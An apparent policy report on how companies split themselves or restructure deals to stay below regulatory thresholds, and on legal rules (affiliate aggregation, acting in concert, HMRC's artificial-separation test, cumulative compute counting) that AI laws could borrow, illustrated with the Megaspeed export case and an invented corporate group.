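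In France, many labor rules begin at 50 employees, including a duty to prepare a formal plan before large layoffs. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50 employees. They estimated that the rules' cost to firms was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

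Their model assumes that firms below the threshold choose to stay small. Some may instead be misreporting their size, since the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees appears smaller in payroll records than in tax filings. Splitting could also explain part of the drop. If one person owns two companies with 45 employees each, data that treat every company separately count them as two small firms. To detect this, researchers need to know who owns the companies, which is why Onji's survey of corporate groups is useful.

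### Mergers that companies no longer had to report

In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust authorities before completing a large merger. A 2001 amendment raised the reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million (Stapp 2019, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*). The amendment changed only which deals companies had to report, so a $40 million merger that harmed competition was still illegal.

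*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) studies the deals that the amendment newly exempted. It uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in these deals with the change in unaffected ones over the same period, so that a general merger boom would not distort the result. Antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of that rise to companies reacting to the weaker scrutiny.

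Stapp objects that the study doesn't show whether the additional mergers harmed competition. Wollmann's later work on American dialysis clinics does find harm. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits and cost $10 million.

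These companies were making deals that they might not have attempted if they had had to report them, which is different from dividing themselves. This matters for AI because the lighter duties in laws such as SB 53 are also mostly duties to report. Some companies may change their behavior to avoid paperwork because it brings them to an official's attention.

Some companies may also adjust deals to stay below the threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes research suggesting that firms successfully manipulate mergers to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

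A recent accusation of this kind involves two AI chip companies. Nvidia took a nonexclusive license to Groq's technology and agreed to hire Groq's key employees, without buying its shares or assets. The companies apparently filed no merger notification. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia suggesting that it had structured the deal to avoid filing one, according to HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026). The letter is only an accusation, and it concerns merger notification rather than a compute threshold.

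### New subsidiaries and the Entity List

Groups that trade in chips may have far more at stake than a Japanese trucking company. In October 2023, BIS added Shanghai Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer, and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing does not automatically cover subsidiaries that Biren registers later.

A subsidiary's founding date alone would not prove evasion, because a growing chip designer may need a new office to hire engineers or win a local grant. An investigator would also want to know whether the subsidiary ordered goods that Biren could no longer buy, and whether its staff and premises were new.

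### What the records show about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company, is the most prominent case in which officials doubt that an AI chip buyer is what it appears to be. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, its founders incorporated it in September 2015 as 7Road International. In March 2023 it took its present name, and ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, became a director that month. In November 2023 Swiftdata, a newly formed Singaporean company, became Megaspeed's sole owner.

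BIS's headquarters test for AI chips also took effect in November 2023, but the timing proves little, since the company had changed owners eight months earlier.

The company register lists Tan Yong Pong as the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm. Swiftdata has since changed its registered address to Megaspeed's office. A holding company's absence from its registered address is weak evidence, because many holding companies have no premises of their own.

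Megaspeed's trade was much larger. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited by The Straits Times. Thairath Online, also citing Bloomberg, reports that the imports were worth many thousands of times the company's cash and that Megaspeed did not explain where the money came from.

A test of operating history based on the date of incorporation would have been misleading for Megaspeed. The company was already seven years old when it took its new name in 2023, so it would have met a three-year minimum, but its earlier years as part of a Chinese gaming group are not evidence of whether it can run a data center.

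### What officials suspect and what Megaspeed answers

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026) issued a joint statement on their investigation of Megaspeed. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes the timeline. Commerce opened the case in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges against the company in their statement.

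Megaspeed is suspected mainly of helping Chinese companies get restricted chips, though Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* notes that investigators have not established any diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysian officials are examining whether a local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, sent imported hardware abroad, although Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that any had left.

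Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed partly concerned who ran it. The authorities did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses involving possibly inaccurate declarations about servers, and said they had received limited information from the United States and elsewhere. But police concluded that she had given them inaccurate information to downplay her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

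Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business is lawful, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*. On November 12 it said it had hired an American law firm to count all its chips and review its compliance with export controls. It has not disclosed how many chips it has, which would help show whether any are missing.

On November 23 BIS added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four affiliated companies in Southeast Asia, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company owned by Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion. That is a lower standard than proof that diversion took place. Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including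 Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* reports that Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS had to name each company separately. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) warns that networks of buyers keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the relevant companies.

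A private ban can have the same gap. Chris McGuire, an export control specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, claims that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and has asked whether Nvidia's "no sell" list included Megaspeed's subsidiaries. This comes from RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a partisan commentary, and the joint statement doesn't address the point.

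None of this is evidence that Megaspeed divided itself to stay below a threshold. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold for remote access took effect on November 19, 2026, years after the company reorganized. The case is better evidence of how long it can take to find out who controls a company, even when two governments are investigating and its main supplier has stopped selling to it.

### Why AI cases would be hard to see

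The Japanese, British and French studies cover ordinary businesses, and the Groq and Megaspeed disputes concern mergers and chips, so none of them shows whether any AI developer has reorganized to escape a model-training threshold. A lack of publicly known cases would be weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

The laws cover very few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025. If Onji's higher estimate of 12.7 percent applied to ten companies, we would expect about one case of splitting, which no statistical method could distinguish from chance.

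The laws are also recent. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August, and New York's act takes effect in January 2027. Even in Japan, where firms could avoid the threshold cheaply and quickly, much of the response took up to a year and a half.

Developers' compute figures are mostly private. British tax officials can see how many firms report turnover just below the VAT threshold, but nobody has comparable data on training runs. If a laboratory stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had run out of money, decided the model was good enough, moved the rest of the work to a sister company, or miscounted the operations.

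### Whether the tax findings carry over

The most obvious difference is that splitting would cost a frontier AI developer more. A trucking group can rename its parcel business and carry on as before, but the people who train a frontier model depend on each other's work every day. If dividing the team made a $175 million training run 2 percent more expensive, the developer would lose $3.5 million. That is more than the $3 million New York can fine a large developer for a repeated violation, and the developer would lose it even if the state would never have imposed a fine.

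But this assumes that the group divides the actual work. S-Line's new company kept the old address and telephone number. A laboratory could similarly register two companies, have each contract for half of the computing, and leave the engineers at the same desks. The cost would be mostly legal fees. A corporate-presence test would be most useful against this kind of split, because the records would still show that one team directed the run.

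The likely benefit of splitting varies greatly between laws. Splitting would not help a company stay below SB 53's revenue threshold, because the law adds affiliates' revenue together. It might exploit the gap in the compute rule, but the group would mainly save the cost of writing and following a safety plan, which is small compared with the cost of training. Larger Japanese parents showed no clear response, which suggests that a rich AI company would not reorganize for so little. Wollmann's results suggest the opposite if the company's main worry is that a report will lead to an investigation.

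Groups may also have easier options than splitting. Before the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could often rent advanced chips abroad without hiding its identity. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cites reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in overseas data centers. Renting on that scale now requires a license, which strengthens the incentive to form a company with no visible Chinese parent.

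If Article 101 of the EU AI Act counts only the provider's own turnover, a group with €50 billion in turnover could lower its maximum fine by almost €1.5 billion by making a small subsidiary the provider. That is about 100,000 times the $15,000 a year that a typical Japanese manufacturer could save, but it matters only to a group that thinks a fine is likely. Such a group could also cite ordinary reasons for having a European subsidiary, such as local contracts and taxes, so its motive might never become public.

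## Legal rules that put a split group back together

A regulator who can't find out why a group created a small subsidiary needs a rule that doesn't depend on the reason. Competition, tax and employment law contain several such rules, some of them decades old. They differ in how much they leave to an official's judgment and in whether a company can work out its status in advance.

### What a group can divide

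To stay below an AI threshold, a group can divide its revenue, its training compute, the roles of trainer and seller, its ownership, or its business over time. A fairly obvious rule addresses each kind of split, but none of the rules is complete.

| What the group divides | Rule that answers it | Case the rule still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue: two sister companies earn $300 million each | Add up the revenue of all affiliates | Companies that share staff and plans but have different owners |
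| Training compute: each company does part of a run | Count all the compute that went into the finished model | Several smaller models that work together |
| Roles: one company trains the model and another sells it | Treat a transfer to an affiliate as a release, or give the seller the trainer's duties | A model that the group never sells and only uses itself |
| Ownership: a parent cuts its stake to 49 percent | Test control in fact, and combine investors who act together | A supplier that the laboratory can't afford to upset |
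| Time: the business moves into a new company | Count the predecessor's figures | Researchers who leave one by one and take no models or chips |

A legislature can probably accept missing the supplier and the departing researchers, since neither is carrying on the group's business, but the other gaps matter more.

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which researchers combined six smaller, freely available models so that each could build on the others' answers. The combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well models follow instructions. If six subsidiaries each trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, the group would have used 5.4 × 10^26 without any model reaching California's threshold. One good test result doesn't show that such a combination is dangerous, but a legislature could count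 models together when a group offers them as a single system, much as the chip rules count linked data centers together.

A duty that begins at release does not cover a model that a group keeps for itself. Starting the duty when training ends would cover these models, though developers would then have to report on some models they later abandon.

### Adding up affiliates automatically

The simplest way to reunite a split group is to write a legal definition that counts its companies together, so that no official has to decide whether to combine them. SB 53 does this for revenue by counting a developer "together with its affiliates". The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which puts extra duties on the largest online platforms, or "gatekeepers", treats the whole group as one "undertaking". This includes every enterprise that another in the group directly or indirectly controls.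 Control means being able to exercise decisive influence, even if nobody has exercised it.

The act presumes that an undertaking has a significant impact on the EU market if it earns at least €7.5 billion there in each of three years and offers the same service in at least three member states. Ten subsidiaries that each earn €800 million a year there would therefore together meet the turnover threshold. A market value of at least €75 billion can replace the turnover.

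The two laws differ in who bears the duties. SB 53 counts a parent's revenue toward the threshold but treats only the laboratory as the developer. Under the Digital Markets Act, the undertaking is the gatekeeper, so the duties fall on the same group whose figures the Commission added up. This makes it harder to leave the duties with a subsidiary that has no money or authority, although the Commission still has to address its decision to a legal person.

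American judges have raised a good objection to automatic aggregation. Federal laws against discrimination at work exempt employers with fewer than 15 or 20 employees, depending on the law. In *Papa v. Katy Industries, Inc.* (1999), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit had to decide when a tiny company in a large group should lose the exemption. The judges reasoned that Congress wanted to spare tiny firms the cost of mastering complicated rules. Even firms with rich owners need this protection, because a rich owner will still close a firm that can't cover its costs. Counting every employee in the group would therefore destroy some of the firms that Congress meant to protect.

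The same could be true of a small software company that a large group owns. The argument is less convincing for a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, because a safety plan costs little compared with the training. So aggregating revenue is easier to justify in a law that also has a compute threshold than in one that uses revenue alone.

### Treating people who act in concert as one

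Rules that add affiliates together reach only companies linked by control. Under New York and Illinois law, unrelated laboratories can also count as one person if they act in concert, but neither law defines that phrase.

Takeover law has developed the idea much further. Under the UK's Takeover Code, an investor who acquires 30 percent of a listed company's votes must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares. Four allies could try to avoid making an offer by buying 10 percent each. The code therefore combines the holdings of people "acting in concert", meaning those who cooperate under a formal or informal agreement to gain control of the company. It also presumes that a company is acting in concert with its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies unless they show otherwise. American securities law requires investors to disclose stakes above 5 percent, and it similarly treats people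 who act as a group in buying, holding or selling the shares as one person.

In both fields the agreement has to concern something specific. Investors who buy the same shares because they read the same newspaper aren't acting in concert. An AI law needs a similar limit, because a laboratory has agreements with its cloud supplier, its data contractors and its investors, all of whom help produce the model. If any agreement were enough, a cloud company that sold computing time to three competing laboratories might count as acting in concert with all of them.

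A workable definition would cover companies that jointly decided how to train a particular model and that each expected to use or profit from the result. A shared training plan would be good evidence of this, but a cloud contract at the usual price would not. Legislators could also borrow the takeover presumption, so that sister companies that each supplied part of a training run would count as one person unless they proved that they had worked independently. The companies could prove this far more easily than an outsider could prove the opposite.

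### Forbidding the split

A group can also divide a service without creating a new company. Under the Digital Markets Act, a service is presumed to be an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company with a marketplace of 60 million users could relaunch it as two marketplaces with 30 million each. Adding up affiliates' users doesn't prevent this, because the threshold applies to each service.

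Under Article 13, an undertaking may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to avoid the thresholds, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means. The Commission can still designate an undertaking that does so as a gatekeeper. If the Commission suspects a split, it can demand whatever information it needs to find out.

A similar clause would be useful in AI law because a developer could fine-tune one base model into a coding model and a chat model, then claim they were two models with separate customers.

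Article 13 is weak because it covers only splits made "in order to" circumvent the thresholds. The owner of the two marketplaces might answer that one is for new goods and the other for used goods, and produce a marketing study as evidence. The Commission can avoid this argument by using a second power. After an investigation, it can designate a company that falls below the numerical thresholds but still has a significant impact, runs an important gateway and holds a lasting position, or soon will. Among other things, it may consider the company's conglomerate structure, without having to show why the company organized itself that way. However, it should aim to finish the investigation within 12 months, which is long compared with the pace of change in AI.

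### Britain's rule on artificially separated businesses

In 1997, British tax officials stopped trying to prove the motive for splitting a business. If a husband runs a pub's bar, with £60,000 in annual sales, and his wife runs its kitchen as a separate business, with £50,000, each is below the £90,000 VAT registration threshold, but their combined sales exceed it.

The *Value Added Tax Act 1994* lets the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), direct that the couple be treated as a single taxable person. HMRC must be satisfied that each person makes taxable sales, that those sales are part of a wider set of activities, and that the business as a whole is large enough to have to register for VAT.

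The power exists only to counter artificial separation. Officials judge whether a separation is artificial by how closely the parties are linked financially, economically and organizationally. The examples below come from *Statement of Practice 4 (1983)*, a policy document that HMRC updated after the law changed. The AI equivalents are hypothetical.

| Type of link | HMRC's examples | Possible equivalent in AI |
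|---|---|---|
| Financial | One part supports another, or couldn't survive without it | One company pays for the other's chips |
| Economic | The parts pursue the same goal or serve the same customers | Both companies work on the same model |
| Organizational | Shared managers, employees, premises or equipment | The same engineers use the same cluster |

HMRC also lists arrangements it would examine more closely. They include bed-and-breakfasts where one business supplies the bed and another the breakfast, and stables where one supplies the stall and another the hay. Genuine franchises are normally safe, even when a franchised shop operates inside another shop.

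The *Value Added Tax Act 1994* originally also required that avoiding registration be one of the main reasons for the arrangement. HMRC explains that this made the power ineffective, because businesses could offer apparently legitimate reasons that were really secondary. Parliament repealed the condition. According to *VATDSAG05150*, a page of HMRC's internal manual, officials must now prove that an artificial separation resulted in VAT avoidance, but not that anyone intended it.

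Motive still plays some part, since the policy document also describes an artificial separation as a "contrived device". But artificiality can be tested without establishing what anyone intended. HMRC's *VATSC11114*, which deals with a different VAT problem, suggests that dividing one business into two may be artificial if the customer gets effectively the same thing as before and the main change is a lower tax bill. The equivalent for an AI group would be two companies that together use the same team and chips to produce the same model as one company did before the split.

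Once HMRC makes a direction, each member becomes liable for all the VAT that the combined business owes, and any breach by the business counts as a breach by each member. HMRC can add a member later and backdate its inclusion to when it began making the relevant sales, but not to before the combined business had to register. Every member therefore owes the duty in Britain, whereas the phrase "acting in concert" in New York and Illinois leaves open which member owes it.

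HMRC can't backdate the direction, so a couple who split their pub for six years before HMRC noticed may keep the tax they avoided. This limit would be more serious for AI regulators, because a duty to assess a model before release would come too late if the group had already trained and released it when the direction arrived.

Businesses also have trouble predicting what HMRC will do. It won't advise on a structure that is only planned. Its manual has a checklist for organizational links, but the public page, *VATDSAG06400*, shows only notices that the content has been withheld. Even specialists can guess wrong. Taxation's *Surprise decision* (2017) discusses a tribunal's finding that Graham and Christine Belcher were running two separate businesses. The columnist had read most of the decision expecting them to lose.

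### The single-employer factors

American labor law reached a similar test by another route. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections and bargaining, declines to handle disputes at radio stations with less than $100,000 in yearly receipts. One station in Mobile, Alabama, was below that figure but belonged to a larger operation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radio Union v. Broadcast Serv* (1965), the justices accepted that the Board could add up the receipts of nominally separate companies that formed one integrated enterprise. There are four factors:

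- how far the companies' operations depend on each other
- whether they have common management
- whether they have common ownership
- whether one office controls labor relations for all of them

Courts later borrowed the factors to decide whether small companies counted as one employer under discrimination law. According to *The Small Firm Exemption and the Single Employer Doctrine*, critics of this practice include Judge Richard Posner, who sat on the Seventh Circuit when it decided *Papa*.

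James Papa worked for Walsh Press, a small subsidiary of Katy Industries, whose companies had more than a thousand employees between them. Katy funded Walsh, set its salaries and had to approve any check above $5,000. Papa lost his job in layoffs that followed Katy's order to drop a Walsh production line. The Seventh Circuit refused to combine the companies, although most people would call them an integrated enterprise. It found three of the test's four factors vague and the fourth, common ownership, useless. Because the factors have no weights, the test also gives no result when some factors support combining companies and others don't.

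The court replaced them with three situations in which a small company loses its exemption: a creditor could have sued the parent for the company's debts, the group split itself up to avoid the discrimination laws, or the parent directed the discriminatory act.

The last of these is the most useful for AI because it depends on who made the decision the law regulates. In a threshold law, that is the decision to train the model, so a parent that directed the run would count as having trained it, even if a subsidiary has its own payroll department. The four factors could give the opposite result, for example when two subsidiaries share a personnel office but their research teams never speak to each other.

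### Why piercing the veil comes too late

The court's first situation is known as piercing the corporate veil. Ball and Ramakrishnan include it among the methods that could stop AI developers from hiding behind subsidiaries, but it is poorly suited to deciding in advance whom a law covers.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court considered who should pay to clean up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan. A subsidiary of CPC International, which later became Bestfoods, had owned the plant from 1965 to 1972. The Court unanimously held that a parent isn't liable merely because it controls a subsidiary that pollutes. To hold the parent liable, the government had to either pierce the corporate veil, which generally requires fraud or some other misuse of the company form, or show that the parent itself had managed the plant's pollution-related operations. The Court sent the case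 back for more findings, partly because a CPC manager who held no position at the subsidiary had played a large part in its environmental affairs.

Both routes concern liability for harm that has already happened, and nobody has been harmed when a developer is about to start training.

Veil piercing is also too narrow. In *Prince v. Appleton Auto, LLC* (2020, reproduced by FindLaw), the same appeals court considered five used-car dealerships in Wisconsin. One man owned all or most of each. A management company he also owned hired and fired the general managers, kept the personnel records and issued identical employee handbooks. The dealerships shared a website that advertised them as the state's "#1 Highest Volume Independent Dealer". But each had its own bank account, tax returns and contracts, and the court declined to count their employees together.

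HMRC would have found all three types of link there. The American court instead asked whether the owner had mixed up the companies' affairs so badly that creditors couldn't tell which company owed them money. An AI group with competent accounting would easily pass that test.

Shannon Prince, the salesman who sued, argued that keeping the dealerships separate was unjust because it defeated his discrimination claim. The court replied that, by this reasoning, anyone with a claim could pierce the veil. A regulator would get the same answer if it argued that a group's structure was unjust because it kept a laboratory below a threshold. State law governs veil piercing, so the outcome also varies by state, and a group can choose where to incorporate its subsidiaries.

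SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. This would have made it easier to collect a penalty from a group, but it would not have helped the developer of a half-trained model determine whether the bill applied.

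The other test in *Bestfoods*, whether the parent itself ran the relevant operations, is more promising. It is similar to asking who directed the training run, and a legislature could include that criterion in its definition of a developer.

### Counting compute across versions of a model

The rules described so far determine which companies count as one. A compute threshold also needs a rule for which training counts toward a single model, because a developer can split training across successive versions.

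Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a threshold. They wrote when President Biden's Executive Order 14110, with its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, was still in force. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.)

The simplest way is to fine-tune a model that is just below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They get this figure from a published scaling law, a formula that relates a model's compute to its prediction error, or loss. They treat a 2 percent fall in loss as the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. Loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so the necessary increase is

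0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 percent, which they round up.

Fine-tuning counts only if it reaches a minimum of 15 percent of the original compute, because ordinary fine-tuning is very common and typically takes less than 1 percent. At the end of 2024, one website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. The 15 percent can come in one round or several. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations gets three more rounds of 5 × 10^24, the extra is 16.7 percent, so the fine-tuning counts and the total is 1.05 × 10^26. If the developer stops at 1.2 × 10^25 extra operations, or 13.3 percent, none of the fine-tuning counts, and the model stays below the threshold even though the sum is 1.02 × 10^26.

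The other proposals adjust the threshold for techniques that save compute:

- **Reusing a model.** A model distilled from an older one would be covered if its "teacher" was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Alternatively, the threshold for such models would be ten times lower.
- **Expanding a model.** Adding untrained parts to a trained model can save 20 to 76 percent of the compute, so the American threshold would fall to 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 on a cautious view.
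- **Using more compute per answer.** Raising inference compute a hundredfold to a thousandfold can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. The law would add the equivalent amount to the model's training total.

The teacher rule is the best of these, because it closes a gap without requiring an estimate of savings. The tenfold reduction has much weaker support. The paper cites a language model distilled with 50 times less compute, but also an experiment in which the best distilled models saved only 60 percent, a factor of 2.5. Customers often choose how long a model runs before it answers, so under the inference proposal a model could cross the threshold months after release because somebody paid for longer answers. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that regulators would find it hard to monitor inference in mathematics and coding, where the possible savings are largest.

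Later laws contain some similar rules, though this doesn't show that legislators used the paper. SB 53 and New York's act count a developer's later fine-tuning with no 15 percent minimum. This improves on SB 1047, which counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act already used the word "cumulative", and one of its recitals mentions fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The Commission's one-third rule also uses a fraction of the original compute, but it applies only to companies other than the original developer.

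The other three proposals have had less success. New York's original act covered distilled models, but the 2026 amendment dropped them. None of the five AI laws appears to lower its threshold for expanded models or to add inference compute to the training total.

The paper also does not address a group that divides the versions among its companies. Its examples involve a single developer. If one company trains the original and a sister company fine-tunes it, a regulator can know exactly how much compute to count but not which company must file the report.

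### Predictable rules and flexible ones

All these techniques involve a trade-off between predictability and resistance to avoidance. A fixed rule, such as 50 percent of the votes or 15 percent of the compute, lets a company work out its position from its own records, but also lets it stay just outside the rule. A purpose-based rule, such as one against artificial separation, covers arrangements that defeat the purpose of the threshold. Officials can apply it to structures that nobody had thought of when the law passed, but an honest company may not know its status until they apply it.

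Experience supports both complaints. Japanese companies clustered just below a fixed VAT limit, while the IRS replaced a test based on all the facts with a flat 25 percent threshold because companies and officials found the threshold easier to use. A motive test is probably the worst choice, because honest companies can't be sure how it will apply to them and, as HMRC found, dishonest ones can easily pass it by giving a plausible explanation.

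Many laws combine a fixed rule with a flexible backstop. For AI, the fixed rule would add up the revenue of companies under common majority control and count all the compute used to train a model. The backstop would let a regulator treat several companies as one if they had strong links and jointly directed the training, whatever their motive.

The fixed rule would not apply to a parent that holds 49 percent of a laboratory while a friendly fund holds another 2 percent. The backstop would cover the laboratory if the parent and the fund had agreed how to vote and the parent's engineers ran the training. A start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model has no such links, so it could ignore the backstop.

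The hard case is an honest laboratory with partial ties to another company. Suppose a technology company owns 40 percent of it, lends it money and rents it chips, but the laboratory's own scientists decide what to train. The two have financial links and perhaps organizational ones, and a new official might judge those links differently from the last one. The laboratory would therefore be less certain of its status under the backstop than under a fixed rule.

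Borrowing a condition from British law would keep that uncertainty small. HMRC can combine businesses only if their total exceeds the registration threshold. If an AI law had the same condition, two companies with combined revenue of $200 million would not become a large developer, however closely they were linked. A company would need legal advice only if adding its partners' revenue would put it over the threshold, and few such companies train frontier models.

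Such a company should be able to get a ruling before it starts training. An AI regulator could offer advance rulings because it would have only a handful of applicants. HMRC refuses to give them, which may be sensible when thousands of pubs and hairdressers could ask. The timetable could follow the Digital Markets Act, which gives the Commission 45 working days to designate a company that reports meeting the Act's thresholds.

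That act also lets a company above the thresholds present evidence that it exceptionally shouldn't count as a gatekeeper. According to a European Union document, Apple reported in November 2025 that its advertising service and Apple Maps had reached the numerical thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway. In AI law, a laboratory might use such a procedure if its majority shareholder were a passive fund whose revenue was unrelated to the laboratory.

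The combination works less well against a group that can train and release a model in a few months, before the regulator notices the links. Backdating every duty would be unfair to companies that had relied on the fixed rule, and nobody can write a pre-release assessment after the release. A reasonable compromise is to apply the decision from the date it is made, but require a full report on any model already available, perhaps within 30 days. The regulator could impose penalties for the earlier period only if the group had concealed the links or ignored a ruling. Motive would then affect the punishment, where courts are used to judging it, but not whether the law applied.

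## The four tests applied to one corporate group

The corporate group in this example is invented, and its figures are deliberately close to the thresholds. A parent company owns all the shares in SalesCo, ComputeCo and ResearchCo. Last year SalesCo earned $460 million from AI software and ComputeCo earned $30 million from renting out chips. ResearchCo trains models and earned nothing. The parent also holds 40 percent of the votes in SpinCo, which earned $50 million by adapting models for SalesCo, its only customer.

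This year ResearchCo used 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a model, and SpinCo used another 0.6 × 10^26 to finish it.

An equally invented law covers a developer if it and its affiliates used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Without SpinCo, the group has $490 million and 0.8 × 10^26 operations, so the law doesn't apply. With SpinCo, it has $540 million and 1.4 × 10^26, and the law does. (If the law counted all the compute in the finished model, as the EU AI Act does, SpinCo's status would affect only the revenue.)

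SpinCo is 14 months old. It sublets a floor from the parent and has 30 employees, all of whom used to work for ResearchCo. It buys all its compute from ComputeCo on credit. At $2.50 per chip-hour, SpinCo's part of the training came to about $105 million, more than twice its yearly revenue.

### One indicator at a time

Under a 50 percent ownership test, SpinCo is outside the group. Under a test of control in fact, the result depends on who holds the other 60 percent. If the 30 employees hold it in equal shares, each has 2 percent, and the parent wins any vote in which at least six of them side with it.

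The EU's method for partner enterprises counts a minority stake in proportion to its size, so it would add 40 percent of SpinCo's figures to the group's. The totals would be $510 million and 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above both thresholds. With a stake of a third or less, the group would not exceed the compute threshold.

SpinCo's premises are real, since 30 people work there every day. Hong Kong's test for service suppliers would accept a rented floor of a suitable size. But SpinCo rents the floor from its parent, so the floor is poor evidence that SpinCo is separate. Renting from the parent isn't strong evidence of dependence either, because start-ups often sublet space from an investor.

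The staff are also real, and there are far more of them than the two employees who satisfied the tribunal in AMTO's case. They all came from ResearchCo, which is suspicious, but researchers do leave together to start companies. It would be more suspicious if they still held unvested shares in the parent, or if ResearchCo's managers still set their work.

SpinCo would fail a three-year test of operating history, like any other start-up of its age.

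American small-business law has a rule that fits SpinCo better than any single indicator. The Small Business Administration (SBA) decides which firms are small enough for certain government contracts, and it counts the receipts and employees of all their affiliates, domestic and foreign. Under its "newly organized concern" rule, described by National Law Review, two businesses are affiliated when:

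- officers, owners or key employees of one business, past or present, create the new one;
- the new business is in the same or a related industry;
- its founders serve as its officers, owners or key employees;
- the first business helps it with contracts, money, know-how, indemnification or facilities.

The rule is meant to stop a large business from creating a spin-off to compete as a small business, according to SmallGovCon's *SBA OHA Explains “Key Employee” for Affiliation Purposes*. The rule can apply even if the old business owns no shares in the new one.

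SpinCo probably meets the first three conditions if its founders were important at ResearchCo, but it can be hard to determine who counts as important. SmallGovCon describes a dispute over who was a key employee, after an SBA office had found two companies, HLS and ResCare, to be affiliated.

The fourth condition may not be met, because SpinCo's help comes from SalesCo, ComputeCo and the parent, not from ResearchCo. An official could instead rely on another part of the SBA's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), which allowed officials to find affiliation where someone exercised control indirectly through a third party.

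### Changing one fact

Subsidiaries can depend on their parents for decades. If SpinCo were four years old, it would pass a three-year test but would still owe ComputeCo $105 million and have SalesCo as its only customer.

Suppose instead that SpinCo rented an office from an unrelated landlord. For 30 people that might cost $300,000 a year, or about 0.3 percent of the cost of its training run. A group that wanted SpinCo to look separate would be willing to pay that. The move would be some evidence of separation if ResearchCo's staff could no longer walk in and use SpinCo's systems, but a lease doesn't show that they have lost that access.

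Outside customers are better evidence, because unrelated buyers have no reason to spend money on improving a group's legal position. Outside sales would also change the group's revenue total. SpinCo's $50 million currently comes from SalesCo, and consolidated accounts leave out sales between companies in the same group. On that basis, the group's revenue is $490 million even with SpinCo included, and the law would never apply. If SpinCo earned the $50 million from outside customers instead, it would look more independent, but the consolidated total would rise to $540 million.

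The invented law avoids this by adding up gross revenue company by company, but the group could fairly complain that this counts some money twice. SB 53 also refers to gross revenue, and its definition doesn't mention sales between affiliates. Legislators should specify whether those sales count, since a group could otherwise argue for whichever method kept it below the threshold.

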